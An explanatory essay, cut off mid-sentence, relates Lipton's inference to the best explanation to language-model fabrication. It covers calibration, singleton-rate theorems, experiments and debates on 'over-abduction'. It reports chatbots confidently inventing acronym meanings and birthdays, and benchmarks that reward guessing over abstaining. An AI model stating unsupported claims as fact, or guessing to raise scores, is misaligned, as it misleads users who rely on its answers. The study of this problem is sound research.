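# Explanatory loveliness, probability and confident fabrication by language models

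## Lovely explanations, likely explanations and three kinds of probability

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots built on such models answer questions in fluent prose. Some of their answers are false but look exactly like the true ones. A model may give a birthday that appears in no record, or cite an article that nobody wrote. The technical literature usually calls this hallucination. A plainer word is fabrication, which covers any specific, plausible and false statement that a model presents as fact.

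Philosophers recognize a similar failing in human reasoning. People often accept a hypothesis because it would make such good sense of what they have seen, even though such a hypothesis can be false. The best-known terms for this problem come from *Inference to the Best Explanation* (2000), an article by the Cambridge philosopher of science Peter Lipton. He called an explanation lovely if it would, if true, provide a great deal of understanding, and likely if it is probably true. A fabricated answer could be described as lovely but unlikely, but whether that explains anything depends on what the two words mean and on how a language model comes to produce one answer rather than another.

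### Inference to the best explanation

Inference to the best explanation (IBE) means accepting a hypothesis, or raising its probability, because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) introduces IBE with a story about two friends, Tim and Harry, who have a row that ends their friendship. Someone later tells you that she has just seen them jogging together, and you conclude that they have made up. You draw that conclusion because a reconciliation would explain the sighting better than anything else you can think of. The sighting does not entail a reconciliation, and you have no statistics on rows and jogging from which to infer one.

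New information can undermine such conclusions, whereas a valid deduction stays valid whatever premises are added. If you learn that Tim and Harry used to run a business together and still have money matters to settle, reconciliation no longer looks like the obvious explanation. They may have combined an unwelcome meeting with their daily exercise.

According to Cabrera's overview, also titled *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the name dates from a 1965 article by the American philosopher Gilbert Harman. Many writers trace the idea back to Charles Sanders Peirce, who called it abduction. In Peirce's pattern, a surprising fact C is observed, C would be a matter of course if A were true, and so there is reason to suspect that A is true. Cabrera points out that this pattern does not compare A with any rivals and justifies only a suspicion. Many commentators therefore read Peirce as describing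 how people come up with hypotheses, and Harman as describing how they choose among them. Either step can fail, since a reasoner may choose badly, or may choose well from what philosophers call a bad lot, a set of candidates that does not contain the truth.

Lipton also noticed that scientists sometimes decline to infer any of the hypotheses on offer. The fuller version of the slogan is therefore that one infers the best available explanation only if it is good enough. The article leaves open how good that must be. The condition matters for what follows because it allows "I don't know" as an answer within the theory.

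### Loveliness and likeliness

One explanation of why smoking opium puts people to sleep is that opium has a dormitive power, meaning a power to cause sleep. This is almost certainly true, but it gives almost no understanding because it only restates the fact. Lipton used it as the standard example of an explanation that is likely but not lovely. An explanation in terms of molecules and nerve cells would be much lovelier. The two are compatible, so a scientist can accept both.

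Lipton used conspiracy theories to illustrate the opposite case, an explanation that is lovely but unlikely, in a 2004 passage quoted in *When inferring to a conspiracy might be the best explanation* (Dentith, 2016). A conspiracy theory may trace many apparently unrelated events to a single source and turn a string of coincidences into parts of one plan. It is lovely because it would explain a great deal if it were true, but it may also be very improbable. Dentith objects to the claim about improbability. Conspiracies do happen, as when Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with devices that cheated emissions tests, and how improbable conspiracy theories are as a class depends heavily on what counts as a conspiracy. The objection is fair, but Lipton's example requires only one theory that ties every fact together and is still improbable, and such theories are easy to find.

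The loveliest explanation may not be the likeliest, so "best" in "inference to the best explanation" (IBE) has to mean one or the other. Lipton rejected likeliness because it would make the theory nearly empty, though it seems the natural choice, since nobody wants to infer an improbable hypothesis. A theory of inference should tell us how people judge what is probable, and the advice to infer the most probable explanation takes those judgements for granted. It is like explaining the success of great chefs by saying that they cook the tastiest food. To be informative, IBE must mean inference to the loveliest explanation, together with the claim that loveliness is a guide to likeliness, meaning that people judge a hypothesis to be probable because of how much it would explain.

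That claim needs an account of what makes an explanation lovely. Lipton listed scope, precision, mechanism, unification and simplicity, which philosophers call explanatory virtues. A better explanation covers more kinds of phenomena, covers them more exactly, shows how the cause produces the effect, brings together things that seemed unrelated, or simplifies the overall picture. Several of these virtues are hard to define. Simplicity, for instance, may be a property of a hypothesis's wording rather than of the hypothesis itself.

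Ignaz Semmelweis's work on childbed fever in the 1840s, a favourite example of Lipton's, shows how loveliness can guide inference. The fever killed many women in one of a hospital's two maternity wards and few in the other. Bad air over the whole district could cause fever, but it could not explain the difference between the wards. Semmelweis noticed that medical students came to the first ward straight from performing autopsies, and inferred that they carried the infection. When they began to disinfect their hands, the fever in that ward declined, so the hypothesis now explained a second contrast, between the ward before and after the disinfecting. The hypothesis that explained the most also turned out to be close to the truth.

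A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that loveliness contributed to Semmelweis's conclusion. On this view he simply compared two groups that differed in one respect, a method John Stuart Mill had described without appealing to explanation. Lipton replied that the match between what would explain most and what scientists judge most probable is too good to be an accident, and that we should expect it if scientists choose hypotheses for their explanatory virtues. This reply concerns how people judge and leaves open whether judging this way leads them to the truth. That question is still disputed, and Lewens (2008), in *In Memoriam*, notes that Lipton never claimed to have a watertight argument on it.

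### Bayes' rule, calibration and abstention

Likeliness is a probability, and probability has its own rule for learning from evidence. Write H for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives the probability of H once E is known:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior probability of H, before the evidence came in. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true, and P(E) is the probability of the evidence overall, whether or not H is true.

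Invented numbers can illustrate the case of Tim and Harry. Suppose 1,000 pairs of friends have quarrelled as badly as they did, and 100 of those pairs have since made up. One in five of the reconciled pairs goes jogging together, which makes 20 pairs, and so does one in a hundred of the other 900, which makes 9. Of the 29 pairs that jog together, 20 have made up, so seeing a pair jogging raises the probability that they have reconciled from 10% to 20/29, or about 69%. If the unreconciled pairs have business to settle and one in ten of them jogs together, there are 90 such pairs instead of 9, and the probability falls to 20/110, or about 18%.

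Statisticians call P(E | H) the likelihood of H, but this is not what Lipton meant by likeliness. Suppose someone proposes that an advertising agency has hired Tim and Harry to jog together for a film. That would make the sighting certain, so the proposal's statistical likelihood is 1. But if only one quarrelling pair in 10,000 gets such an offer, then on average 0.1 of the thousand pairs would be jogging for a film, compared with 29 jogging for other reasons, so the proposal's probability is less than 0.5%. Lipton's likeliness corresponds to this last figure, P(H | E). Bayes' rule contains no term for explanation, although some philosophers would give the best explanation a higher probability than the rule allows.

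One test of whether someone's probabilities are good is calibration, the agreement between confidence and frequency. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, illustrate it with a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. Researchers often measure miscalibration by the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers, where zero is perfect. But calibration alone does not amount to knowledge. In a place where it rains on a third of all days, a forecaster who announces 33% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

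Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Under Lipton's proviso, a system should abstain when even the best explanation is not good enough. A system that can abstain need not fabricate when it has gaps in its knowledge, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the view that hallucination is inevitable.

### How developers make a language model

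In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers fit a model to predict what comes next at each point in a very large collection of text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "Paris is the capital of", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and after enough training it assigns a high one to "France". The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. The lower the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, the larger the penalty in training, so an ideal model would reproduce the frequencies of the source text exactly. Kalai and colleagues describe pretraining as optimising "plausibility, not correctness". The two overlap a good deal, because much of what people write is true.

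A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. They then usually train it with rewards. In one common method, people rate or compare the model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the model so that its answers score highly with that program. For mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically and reward the model for correct ones. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, point out that all such rewards apply to single answers, not to a spread of probabilities. A model gets the most reward by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. In practice, developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model, which preserves some of the spread.

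The last influence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Developers use benchmark scores to compare versions of a model and to help choose its data, design and training method. Kalai and colleagues surveyed popular benchmarks and found that most mark each answer as either right or wrong, and an abstention usually counts as wrong.

### Text probability, truth probability and stated confidence

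Wagner and Abend discuss the question "When was Mark Bils born?" with the sample answer "March 22, 1958". A model could return that date even if its training text mentioned Bils often but never gave his birthday. The answer would then have at least three different probabilities.

The first is the text probability, which the model gives to this string of words as a continuation of the question. If it is 80%, the model would write the same words in about eight attempts out of ten. The second is the truth probability, the probability on the evidence that Bils really has this birthday. It is tiny, because even somebody who had worked out the correct year from the date of a university degree would have only about a one in 365 chance of guessing the day. The third is the model's stated confidence, which is the answer it gives when asked how sure it is, such as "60%". These figures are invented,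 but the way developers build models doesn't force the three to agree.

Wagner and Abend argue that a model can give a poorly supported date a high text probability without being overconfident. If the aim is to be right as often as possible, the model should always give its best guess, even when that guess is unlikely to be right. They compare this to predicting the tosses of a coin that lands heads somewhat more than half the time. With the same aim, a player should say "heads" every time. The probability that the player says "heads" is then 100%, but the probability of heads is still only somewhat more than half. They consider it a category error to treat the first probability as an estimate of the second.

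A string can also have a modest text probability when the claim it expresses is certain. For example, a model that has the capital of France right may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris". Researchers can add up the probabilities of strings that mean the same thing, but Wagner and Abend note that it is hard to say where a string such as "probably heads" belongs.

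Before any reward training, the text probability reflects what people write, and people do not write about things in proportion to how often they occur. Language models have tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Writers are also sometimes wrong. Wagner and Abend use survey figures in which about 80% of American adults say that the Earth is round, 10% say that it is flat and 10% say that they are not sure. A model that matched these shares perfectly would give one user in ten the unhedged answer that the Earth is flat. The text probabilities of a pretrained model would equal truth probabilities only if its training text contained nothing but accurate reports, with each kind of event reported in proportion to how often it happens.

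Of the three, only the truth probability corresponds to Lipton's likeliness. A model can therefore produce probable text whose claims are unlikely to be true, and better text prediction does not by itself prevent this.

Whether stated confidence comes closer to the truth has to be measured. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a typical procedure. The experimenters show a model a question and its earlier answer, then ask it to choose among ten phrases, from "No chance" (under 10%) to "Almost certain" (over 90%). They cannot get the truth probability this way, so they have to use the share of correct answers over many questions instead.

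By that standard the three quantities differ widely. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports results on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. Average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than the share of correct answers, and 25 to 60 points higher than the probability the models assigned to their answers as text. These were weak models, with 16% to 29% of their answers correct, and stronger ones may show smaller gaps. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a different fault. For one group of wrong answers, models gave a confidence near zero when the answer appeared to come from the user, and up to 60% when it appeared to be their own. The truth of an answer does not depend on who gave it, so this confidence cannot be a measure of truth alone.

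*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which stated confidence was more closely related to whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than to whether the answer was right. Token probabilities, after a correction for calibration, stayed closer to correctness.

This result is in tension with the advice of Wagner and Abend, who want models to report probabilities in words or numbers and want researchers to stop taking them from token probabilities. Earlier comparisons of the two approaches are also mixed, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which one does better can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same. It can also depend on the language. On AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice examination in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal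 Confidence* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probability, while in English the two were about equal.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. Wagner and Abend argue about what a text probability estimates, and they concede that present models often state their confidence badly. Kumaran measured how much information a text probability carries about correctness. It may carry a lot, especially in a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter and the problem of different wordings disappears. But a text probability can be informative about correctness without being the probability that the answer is correct, just as a thermometer on a sunny wall carries information about the air temperature without showing it accurately.

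### Four possible sources of fabrication

These distinctions make it possible to test the idea that fabricated answers are lovely and unlikely. If fabrication comes from a preference for lovely answers, models should go wrong mainly where a false answer would explain more than the true one, and much less where neither would explain anything. If it comes from a poor set of candidates, it should matter whether the options include the true answer and whether they include "none of these". If it comes from misweighted evidence, a model with the right candidates and the right data should still depart from Bayes' rule and reach the wrong probabilities. It is also possible that none of these accounts fits, and that models fabricate because their training rewards guessing more than not answering. The known cases of fabrication may share one of these sources, or each may have its own.

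## Invented birthdays and acronyms

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude described a fund on the New York Stock Exchange called the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included an "I don't know" or a question about where the user had seen the letters.

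An earlier OpenAI paper describes a similar test. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Questions about birthdays and acronyms are a good place to start because they leave almost nothing to reason about. A model asked for Mark Bils's birthday, for example, either retained the date from its training text or has to guess.

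### Writing answers and recognizing them

Kalai and colleagues explain these errors with a reduction, a proof that one task is at least as hard as another. Here, writing valid answers is at least as hard as classifying proposed answers as valid or not. They prove that a model whose probabilities classify answers badly must also make errors when writing them, provided that the model matches its training text in one respect.

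Among all plausible strings of some kind, such as sentences that give a person a birthday, let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of errors, with sizes |V| and |E|. Let p be the distribution that the training text comes from. The proof assumes that this text contains no errors, so p gives E a probability of zero. Let p̂ be the model's distribution over text. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to strings in E.

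Now imagine a test in which half the items come from p, and are therefore valid, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. The model never sits this test. Instead, a simple rule turns its text probabilities into a classifier: a string counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. The share of items that this rule gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" is short for "is it valid". The theorem is

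err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the strings above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The inequality follows from the two ways the classifier can go wrong. The first is to accept an error. Each error comes up in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes such an accepted error with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high. These mistakes therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

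The classifier can also reject a valid string because the model gave it too little probability. Each valid string is half as likely in the test as in the training distribution, so the share of training text at or below the threshold is twice the rate of these mistakes. A calibrated model must produce strings at or below the threshold as often as they appear in the training text, give or take δ. At most |V| of these strings are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so very little of this output can be valid and the rest must be errors.

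As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a certain kind of text mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often. A model has learned 800 of these birthdays, and the other 200 do not appear in its training sample. If we ignore 29 February, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so V has 1,000 members and E has 364,000. For each of the 200 unknown people, the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each of the resulting sentences has a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects them all, including the 200 that are true. These 200 make up 20% of the training distribution and so 10% of the test, which makes err_iiv 10%. The 800 known birthdays have a total probability of 80% in both the model and the text, so δ is zero, and |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 19.7%. The model's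 actual rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

### Facts that appear only once

In the example, we knew the sample had missed 200 people. A developer with a large collection of text doesn't know what is missing from it, but can estimate how much with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies and 30 of them are the only specimens of their species, about 30% of further catches should belong to species not yet in the collection.

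The method works for the birthdays too. On average, a random sample of 1,600 sentences about the 1,000 people leaves out about 200 of them and mentions about 320 exactly once. The singleton rate, Kalai and colleagues' term for the share of sentences that give the birthday of someone mentioned only once, is then 320/1,600, or 20%. The missing people also account for about 20% of the distribution.

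Their second theorem puts the two ideas together. For facts with no pattern to them, any method of training satisfies, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The guarantee is weaker when the data are limited. With a billion examples, the third term is only half a percentage point and the guaranteed minimum error rate is 19%. With a million, the third term is nearly 12 points and the minimum falls below 8%.

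The proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues relies on the fact that training cannot depend on an answer that never appeared in the training data. One can therefore treat the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training. Whatever the method, its classifier then has an expected error rate of one half on those questions, and the first theorem implies that this leads to errors in what the model writes. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated procedure that does about as well as the bound allows. It memorizes every answer it has seen, abstains on the other questions at the rate found in the training text, and otherwise guesses at random.

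The theorem fits some familiar observations. Models seldom get the capital of a country or Einstein's birthday wrong, because both appear many times in their training text. They are more likely to get a birthday wrong if it appears only in one obituary. Fabricated references to publications are harder to explain with the theorem, since authors and publishers usually mention a work in several places.

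### What the theorem assumes

The second theorem assumes that each correct answer is drawn at random from the possible answers, independently of every other answer. This is nearly true of birthdays, but false of sums, which follow rules, and of most scientific questions. The theorem also assumes that each fact has only one wording, and that users ask about the same things, in the same proportions, as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if these two assumptions fail, or if the training text contains errors.

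An earlier version of the theorem assumed that all unseen facts have the same expected probability. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop this assumption and show that as long as true statements are rare among the possible ones, a model that often goes beyond its training data must fabricate at a comparable rate, however much data it has.

The most important assumption in practice is that δ is small. Suppose the model in the birthday example said "I don't know" whenever it lacked a date. It would give 20% of its probability to a sentence that the training text never contains, so δ would be 20% and the guaranteed error rate would fall to zero. Such a model would make no errors, but pretraining would penalize it heavily wherever the text gives one of the unknown birthdays.

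Kalai and colleagues show that this pressure is general. Suppose we multiply the probability of every string above the threshold by some factor, then rescale the distribution so that it sums to one. As the factor moves away from one, the training penalty changes at a rate whose size is exactly δ. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment in the right direction lowers the penalty, and training will tend to find it. Adding honest abstentions to the training text does not remove the problem, because the model learns how often writers say they don't know but still has to produce a date as often as writers do.

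These results apply to a model straight after pretraining. Fabrication is avoidable in general. OpenAI gives the example of a program that uses a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues even conclude that a well-trained assistant should be poorly calibrated, meaning in the probabilities it assigns to text. An assistant that admits ignorance of every obscure birthday predicts poorly what people write, but its stated confidence may still be perfectly calibrated.

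The three chatbots that misread "PGGB" had undergone much more training after pretraining, so the theorems do not show that they had to fabricate. Kalai and colleagues argue that fabrication persists because of benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

### A test with films and invented biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how singletons, calibration and fabrication are related by building the training data themselves. They started with bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. The facts came from the film database IMDb, and each listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Miao and Kearns could set the singleton rate anywhere from 0% to 100% by repeating some facts more than others. In the first experiment, each model learned from 10,000 statements and then generated another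 10,000.

As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A slope of one half is consistent with the theory, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, because miscalibration rose too. But the singleton rate alone predicts poorly how much a model will fabricate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relation varied so much between kinds of model that they recommend drawing only qualitative conclusions.

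They then made some models miscalibrated on purpose, without changing the singleton rate, by counting a small part of the training data twice. In models trained on 5,000 statements, counting 312 of them twice (about 6%) halved the rate of false statements in some cases. When they counted all the data twice, the effect disappeared, as it should, because the proportions were unchanged. This experiment is better evidence than the straight line because it changes one of the theory's quantities and leaves the other fixed.

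The results for neural language models were more complicated. Miao and Kearns wrote 10,000 biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, home town, employer and other details, and trained four small models on samples with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. In one model, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut fabrication by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas it would have kept improving slowly with ordinary training. In two versions of GPT-2, the same late repetition increased fabrication. Repetition at the start of training reduced it, but only by 8% to 10%.

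GPT-2 is closer in design to today's chatbots than T5 is, so the smaller figure is probably more relevant. All four models are tiny by current standards. The test was also not fully independent of the theory, since the journal's listed reviewers have the initials and affiliations of two of the theory's authors. The results support the direction of both effects but don't establish their size in a large model.

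### Facts that a model has seen but cannot keep

In the cases so far, models fabricated because the facts were missing from their training data. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that a model may fabricate even if it was trained on every fact. They consider a model with limited memory that must give each possible statement a score between 0 and 1 for being one of the true facts it was trained on. The facts are random, like telephone numbers, and make up a tiny fraction of the possible statements.

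Storing facts exactly takes a lot of memory, but a system can save some by tolerating mistakes. In the simplest case, it accepts every true statement and a small share ε of the false ones, which requires log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. Accepting one in 1,000 false statements requires about 10 bits per fact, and halving that rate requires one more bit per fact. Because there are vastly more false statements than true ones, the system accepts many of them even at a low rate.

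Guo and Li prove that, under the usual logarithmic penalty, a model short of memory does best by giving every fact high confidence, most false statements none, and the remaining false statements the same high confidence as the facts. This strategy is better than forgetting some facts or becoming less sure of all of them. They found this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on the identification numbers of real books. In their setting, a threshold on confidence cannot separate the fabrications from the facts.

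### A birthday explains nothing

None of these accounts mentions explanation. If Kalai had been born on 15 June, that would explain nothing that a birthday of 3 July would not. All 365 dates are equally unlovely, in Lipton's sense, so a preference for lovely answers could not have led the models to choose the dates they gave, or to give a date instead of answering "I don't know".

Expanding an acronym is slightly closer to explaining something, because the proposed meaning should at least account for the letters. "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" accounts for "PGGB", but the fund that Claude named doesn't, because it has no word beginning with B. Looking like an answer evidently matters more in a fabrication than explaining anything does.

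A defender of the philosophical account could reply that it concerns only questions where some hypotheses are better than others, which excludes birthdays. The mathematics partly supports this restriction. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that the earlier version of the theorem treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true. A model could then hardly ever discover anything, because the true statements it had not seen would be lost among a vast number of false ones. In science, existing knowledge makes some untested hypotheses much more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues call these more plausible hypotheses the frontier, and they describe discovery as abductive, meaning that it starts from a plausible guess.

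Discoveries and fabrications then have the same source. If one frontier hypothesis in five is true, a model that proposes them will produce on average four falsehoods for each discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models on the November 2024 version of a materials database and tested whether they could name materials added by September 2025. The models made more discoveries when more of the chemical systems in their training data appeared only once. In a further test of one model, on materials held back from the original database, fabrications rose along with discoveries.

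These experiments did not measure whether the models favour hypotheses that explain more, so they leave the role of loveliness in science open. They do show that it could have a role on the frontier, where explanatory virtues might help to separate better guesses from worse ones. Guessing an unrecorded birthday involves no such frontier, yet models fabricate birthdays too, so loveliness cannot be the general cause of fabrication.

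### The appearance of abduction

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, go further and deny that language models infer explanations at all. They argue that a model produces text from learned associations, and that the text looks like reasoning because the training data is full of people's inferences to the best explanation. Asked why a car might not start on a cold morning, a model may mention a weak battery and thick oil, then call the battery the most likely cause. A mechanic could give the same answer after comparing the two hypotheses, but on their view the model gives it because it has learned that such answers usually end by naming a most likely cause.

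They also observe that a careful person sometimes says more information is needed, while a model tends to offer an explanation anyway. They call this tendency "over-abduction". In Lipton's terms, the model does not apply the condition that even the best available explanation has to be good enough.

The word describes the behaviour well, but it suggests the wrong cause. Models guess just as readily when asked for a date, where there is nothing to explain, so they are too ready to answer questions in general. Floridi and colleagues themselves mention a more ordinary cause, that training text may seldom contain the words "I don't know". This can be only a partial explanation, since the theorems above show that a calibrated model would still fabricate if the text contained plenty of abstentions.

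Floridi and colleagues address the objection that if models do not infer anything, comparing them with people who do is misguided and encourages users to treat them as minds. They reply that the comparison concerns only the form of the output, and that the resemblance is systematic enough to need explaining. This is reasonable, although it means that "over-abduction" names a pattern in the text and not a process that produces it.

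A related objection is that human abduction relies on knowledge of causes. People infer fire from smoke because they know that fire produces smoke, while a model has only been trained on text in which the two words appear together. Floridi and colleagues concede much of this, since they hold that models have no physical experience of causes. But they argue that written language records so many causal relations that learned associations are often enough to imitate causal reasoning.

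A more serious objection is that models sometimes match or beat people on tests of reasoning, including abstract analogies, which is hard to explain as mere imitation. Floridi and colleagues reply that the models' training data may have included many similar problems. They compare the models to a student who has studied the worked solutions but struggles when the format changes.

That reply was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that in 2026 frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem about polynomials, and to a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that breaks down in finite time. The models had no worked solutions to these problems to imitate. Even if we call the process statistical, it can still find something that is both new and true.

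### Can a language model check its answers?

Floridi and colleagues rest much of their case on verification. On a traditional picture, science proposes hypotheses and then tests them, and they hold that language models do only the first. They take a model's need for search engines or calculators as confirmation that it cannot verify anything by itself. They make a similar argument about "reasoning" models, which write out hidden working before they answer. In their view, this changes nothing fundamental, because the working is also a string of predicted tokens.

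Whether they are right depends on the question. A model can check some answers by writing out the steps. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The correct answer is 1. The model reads the word as a few chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, got it right by spelling the word out letter by letter, without any outside tool. R1 was still predicting tokens, as Floridi and colleagues say, but the example shows that predicting tokens can include checking.

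A model can also check its answers against each other. Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models 4,326 factual questions, had each model answer twice, and then asked the same model whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained. According to the published scores, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from about 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. Correct answers also fell, by 3 to 13 percentage points depending on the model. The check catches a birthday that changes between attempts, as Kalai's did, but not a false date that the model gives every time.

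Other questions need outside evidence. A model that can search the web may find a birthday it never learned. According to Guo and Li's analysis, this works so well because a model that can consult an external record is no longer limited by its own memory. Programs can similarly check calculations. For example, according to the Jacobian conjecture, a certain kind of polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse. Anyone with algebra software can test a proposed counterexample by computing one determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place.

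Machine-checked proofs are the clearest case of verification. In 2026 AI systems write proofs in formal languages, and a separate program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, however probable or convincing the text is. Uzunoglu and colleagues used a language model less formally, to check and revise the proofs in their own paper, which is also a form of verification but lacks the same guarantee.

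Floridi and colleagues could accept all of this and still reply that the tools do the verifying. They are largely right about a model that answers at once and from memory. But they count new evidence, experiments and debate among the safeguards of human reasoning, and these also come from outside the reasoner's head. A chemist can verify a weight even though she needs a balance to do it. The need for tools therefore does not distinguish models from people, and "cannot verify" is no longer true of systems that have the tools.

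A model may have a check available and still not use it or accept the result. OpenAI's paper warns that search does not remove the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing. If a person's birthday appears in no public record, no search, program or proof will supply it, and the only correct response is to abstain.

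## An examination whose correct answer has been removed

When a language model guesses somebody's birthday, one of the 365 dates it can choose from is right, but sometimes none of the answers under consideration is true. In 1989 the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen based the best-known objection to inference to the best explanation (IBE) on this possibility. Experimenters can also create this situation by deleting the correct option from a multiple-choice question and seeing what a language model does.

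### The best of a bad lot

IBE can only compare hypotheses that somebody has thought of, so the winner may be, in van Fraassen's phrase, "the best of a bad lot". His argument, which Shaffer (2021) quotes in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, goes roughly like this:

1. IBE selects the hypothesis that explains the evidence best among those available.
2. To believe a hypothesis is at least to think it more likely to be true than not.
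3. Comparing the available hypotheses shows which is better than which, but not whether the true one is among them.
4. The winner therefore deserves belief only if the truth was already likely to be among the candidates.
5. We have no general reason to think that it was. People hardly ever consider every possible explanation, and they have no special gift for hitting on the true one.

Suppose a plumber can think of three possible causes of a leak. Experience with similar leaks gives a probability of 0.4 that the true cause is one of the three. If it is, the probability that it is a corroded joint is 0.8. Write S for the claim that the truth is in the set, and H for the best candidate. Then

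P(H) = P(S) × P(H | S) = 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

Out of 1,000 such leaks, 400 have one of the three causes and 320 come from a corroded joint. A plumber who considers only those three causes will be 80% sure it is the joint but right only 32% of the time. The joint would be more likely than not only if P(S) were above 0.625.

More evidence may not help. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of two candidates' probabilities depends only on their priors and on how probable each makes the evidence. A further test could raise the joint's share within the set from 0.8 to 0.99 and still leave P(S) at 0.4. To learn whether the test counts against the whole set, the plumber would have to know how probable its result is if none of the three causes is the real one, which is hard to estimate when nobody has thought of the other causes.

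### Changing the rule

Lipton and the philosopher Alan Musgrave both require the best explanation to be good enough, which would stop the plumber from picking one of the three causes if all were far-fetched. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has supplied a criterion for "good enough", and Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations of Inference to the Best Explanation*, shows why it is hard to find one. If the criterion is so strict that any hypothesis meeting it already deserves belief, comparing that hypothesis with rivals adds nothing. If it is looser, ordinary hypotheses meet it too easily. In Davey's example, a tenant wakes up to a filthy kitchen, is angry with one of two flatmates, and blames that one without thinking of the other. The accusation is plausible, but the evidence does not support it. Requiring a minimum number of hypotheses would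 not help, because an angry person can think of seven and still miss the obvious one.

The philosopher Theo Kuipers weakened the conclusion instead. He noticed that IBE moves from a comparison (this hypothesis explains better than those) to an absolute claim (it is true). His rule concludes only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals are. The bad-lot objection does not apply to this rule, since one of three false estimates of a city's population can be closer than the other two. But knowing that an estimate is the closest of the three is not enough to decide whether to believe it.

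Shaffer thinks van Fraassen asks too much. An ideal reasoner would know every possible hypothesis, but real people can choose only among those somebody has formulated. Shaffer thinks it is reasonable for them to accept the best of these provisionally and keep looking. Davey replies that accepting a theory in this sense is not the same as believing it. Around 1820, physicists agreed that Augustin Fresnel's wave theory explained the behaviour of light better than any rival, but many still did not believe it because it could not explain some results. The plumber's case supports Davey, because even someone who is not an ideal reasoner can see that a hypothesis with a probability of 0.32 is probably false.

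### The catch-all hypothesis

A simple way to make sure that the truth is in the set is to add a hypothesis that says "none of the others". If the candidates are H₁ to Hₙ, the new one is

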